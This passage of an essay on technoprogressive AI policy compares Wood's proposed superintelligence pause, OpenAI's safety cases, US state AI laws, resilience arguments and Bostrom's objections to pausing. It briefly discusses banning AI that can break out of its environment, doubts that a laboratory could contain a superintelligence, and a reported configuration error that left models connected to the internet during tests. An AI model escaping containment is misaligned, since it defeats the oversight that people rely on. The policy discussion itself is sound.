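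He rejects relying on care alone because careful organizations would lose the race to reckless ones. He prefers a pause on superintelligence. If scientists made poor progress in predicting what AI systems can do, he would be willing to extend the pause to all new AI. If they made good progress, he might relax it and let a single global body build superintelligence.

The pause that Wood favors depends on a clear list of forbidden steps. He starts from *A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI. The proposal would ban AI systems that can break out of their environment or improve other AI systems at machine speed. Developers would need licenses to train and use powerful models, and would have to give a valid justification of a model's safety before deploying it. Wood admits that a change that isn't on the list might unexpectedly make a system dangerous.

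Wood thinks countries would agree to a pause mainly because no country gains by winning a race to its own destruction. He also believes that passive AI, which gives answers but doesn't act on its own, could deliver most of the benefits people want from AI. Countries that gave up some of their AI ambitions would receive a guaranteed share of those benefits. He insists that the agreement include both the United States and China. Even people who hope to end aging would lose fairly little from a pause if he is right about passive AI. But if he is wrong, the pause could lead to millions of preventable deaths a year, and governments would have a strong motive to cheat.

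Wood's 2026 design commitments don't tie him to any one of the four choices. He offers them as a checklist for judging laws, institutions and technologies, not as legislation. He wants caution to grow with the scale, irreversibility and uncertainty of the possible harm, and he rejects both "move fast and break things" and banning anything uncertain. The threshold formula is similar, since a larger L justifies demanding proof at a lower p. But Wood gives no numbers, so two people could accept all of his commitments and still disagree about whether to allow a particular AI.

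Wood would also place an "exceptionally high burden of proof" on any arrangement that people couldn't easily challenge, reverse or escape. This applies both to a company with a superintelligence and to some of the remedies. A single global body with the only superintelligence would have more power than any company, and an agency enforcing a worldwide pause would also need great power. By his standard, people who propose these bodies have to show how the public could correct or abolish them.

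Before the London conference in September 2026, London Futurists asked how society could stop powerful, short-sighted groups from ignoring or subverting its decisions. About 140 people attended, with views on everything "from the Singularity to the minimum wage", according to the IEET's October newsletter. The institute announced a policy handbook afterwards, but the meeting produced no new declaration like the one from Paris. The handbook's outline lists fifty topics, including clinical trials, basic income and democratic uses of AI. Each chapter will have about 1,100 words for immediate and longer-term policies, which should make it more specific than the 2014 Declaration. The institute also said it was exploring a second conference in Scotland in 2027.

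### Safety cases, state laws and resilience

Current practice is less demanding than most of these proposals. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. The company must review a model before staff can use it and before releasing it to the public. It has also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

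This resembles the regulation of medicines, but without an independent regulator. OpenAI takes some account of the danger Wood sees in testing by checking a model before its own staff use it. But the company both makes the safety case and decides whether to accept it, and it profits from releasing models early.

Three American states have passed laws requiring some outside scrutiny of AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which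 is at most 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as a first for a state law.

None of these laws makes a developer prove to a public agency that a model is safe before releasing it. If the evidence is unclear, development continues, as it would under the proactionary principle. But the laws make it easier for people outside the company to find evidence of danger, through incident reports, whistleblowers and audits. This would help anyone who had to justify a restriction, which is hard to do when only the company knows what went wrong.

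Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think that people on both sides pay too much attention to AI's abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will change more slowly and will largely determine the pace of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet instead of treating it like a separate species. All three now say that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, so these critics concentrate on slowing AI down.

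The three accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case proof that one company's model is safe does little to protect anyone from the others. They want society to become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense. In the threshold example, if better defenses against cyberattacks and epidemics reduced p from 4 percent to 2 percent, a demand for proof would no longer be worth a year's delay. This argument is good if the danger comes mainly from people misusing AI, but weaker if it comes from an AI that can get around any defense people have thought of.

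Kapoor and colleagues give an example from medicine that is useful to technoprogressives. Many people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly. Skeptics reply that clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether researchers could speed up the trials, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. If an AI discovered a cure for aging, reforms that made the cure available a year sooner would save as many lives as building the AI a year earlier, without adding to the danger from AI. A technoprogressive who wants both caution about AI and longer lives has good reason to start by reforming trials.

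### Pauses and data centers

Technoprogressives disagree about whether to stop AI development. Wood wants a pause on superintelligence, while Hughes mostly wants to change who controls AI. In his London address, Hughes said that the left can't defeat "billionaire accelerationism by advocating for stagnation", because workers won't support a movement that promises them less while billionaires promise endless energy and long lives. He was criticizing hostility to technology in general, and he also warned that innovation without democratic regulation risks catastrophic harm. Still, he seems unlikely to lead a campaign for a long pause.

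Others at the IEET are closer to Wood. Matteo Rossi MacDermant, a colleague of both men, interviewed Wood about safer ways to develop AI in *Technoprog AI Safety* (2026). The episode notes direct listeners to Yudkowsky and Soares's book and to several groups that campaign for a pause, including Pause AI and People For a Pause.

The same people have been less enthusiastic about stopping data center construction. In its May newsletter, the IEET asked whether a moratorium was technoprogressive and recommended a Jacobin essay by Holly Buck, who argues that the left should try to democratize AI instead of opposing data centers. Hughes and MacDermant had reached a similar view in their own discussion, preferring to turn the fight over data centers into a campaign for a cleaner, more modern energy system.

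Unlike a pause on superintelligence, which restricts what developers may train, a moratorium on data centers restricts construction whatever the computers are for. It would hold back a hospital's narrow AI as well as a dangerous model, and would leave less computing power to share under universal basic compute. Companies might also build elsewhere. But a town can block a data center without waiting for China and the United States to sign a treaty. People who think the danger is close may therefore prefer a moratorium, which is cruder but already available, to a pause that might never happen.

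Bostrom gives many reasons to fear that a pause would backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries, or governments might exempt their armed forces, which would make work on AI more secret and more destructive. Computers might keep improving during the pause, causing a dangerous leap in AI when it ended. A temporary pause might become permanent, or the agency that enforced it might become tyrannical. He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company gives up part of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new agency and ends when a rival catches up. But he admits that any lead is now only a few months long, which would leave little time to prove anything.

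Wood thinks an international pause could last longer than its critics expect, because narrow AI could help inspectors watch for forbidden work, and people would have less reason to cheat once they understood the danger and saw what passive AI could do for them. No government has yet tried a pause of this kind, so these hopes are untested, as are some of Bostrom's fears.

They also disagree about when to stop. Bostrom would generally pause after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can learn most from each month of work. Wood would stop before anyone builds a superintelligence, because he doubts that even an extremely secure laboratory could contain one. Bostrom's later pause would produce better evidence if people can safely contain such a system while they study it. Otherwise, developers need to stop earlier and rely on what they can learn from weaker models. The configuration error that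 left Anthropic's models connected to the internet during tests supports Wood's caution, because the developers believed the models were contained.
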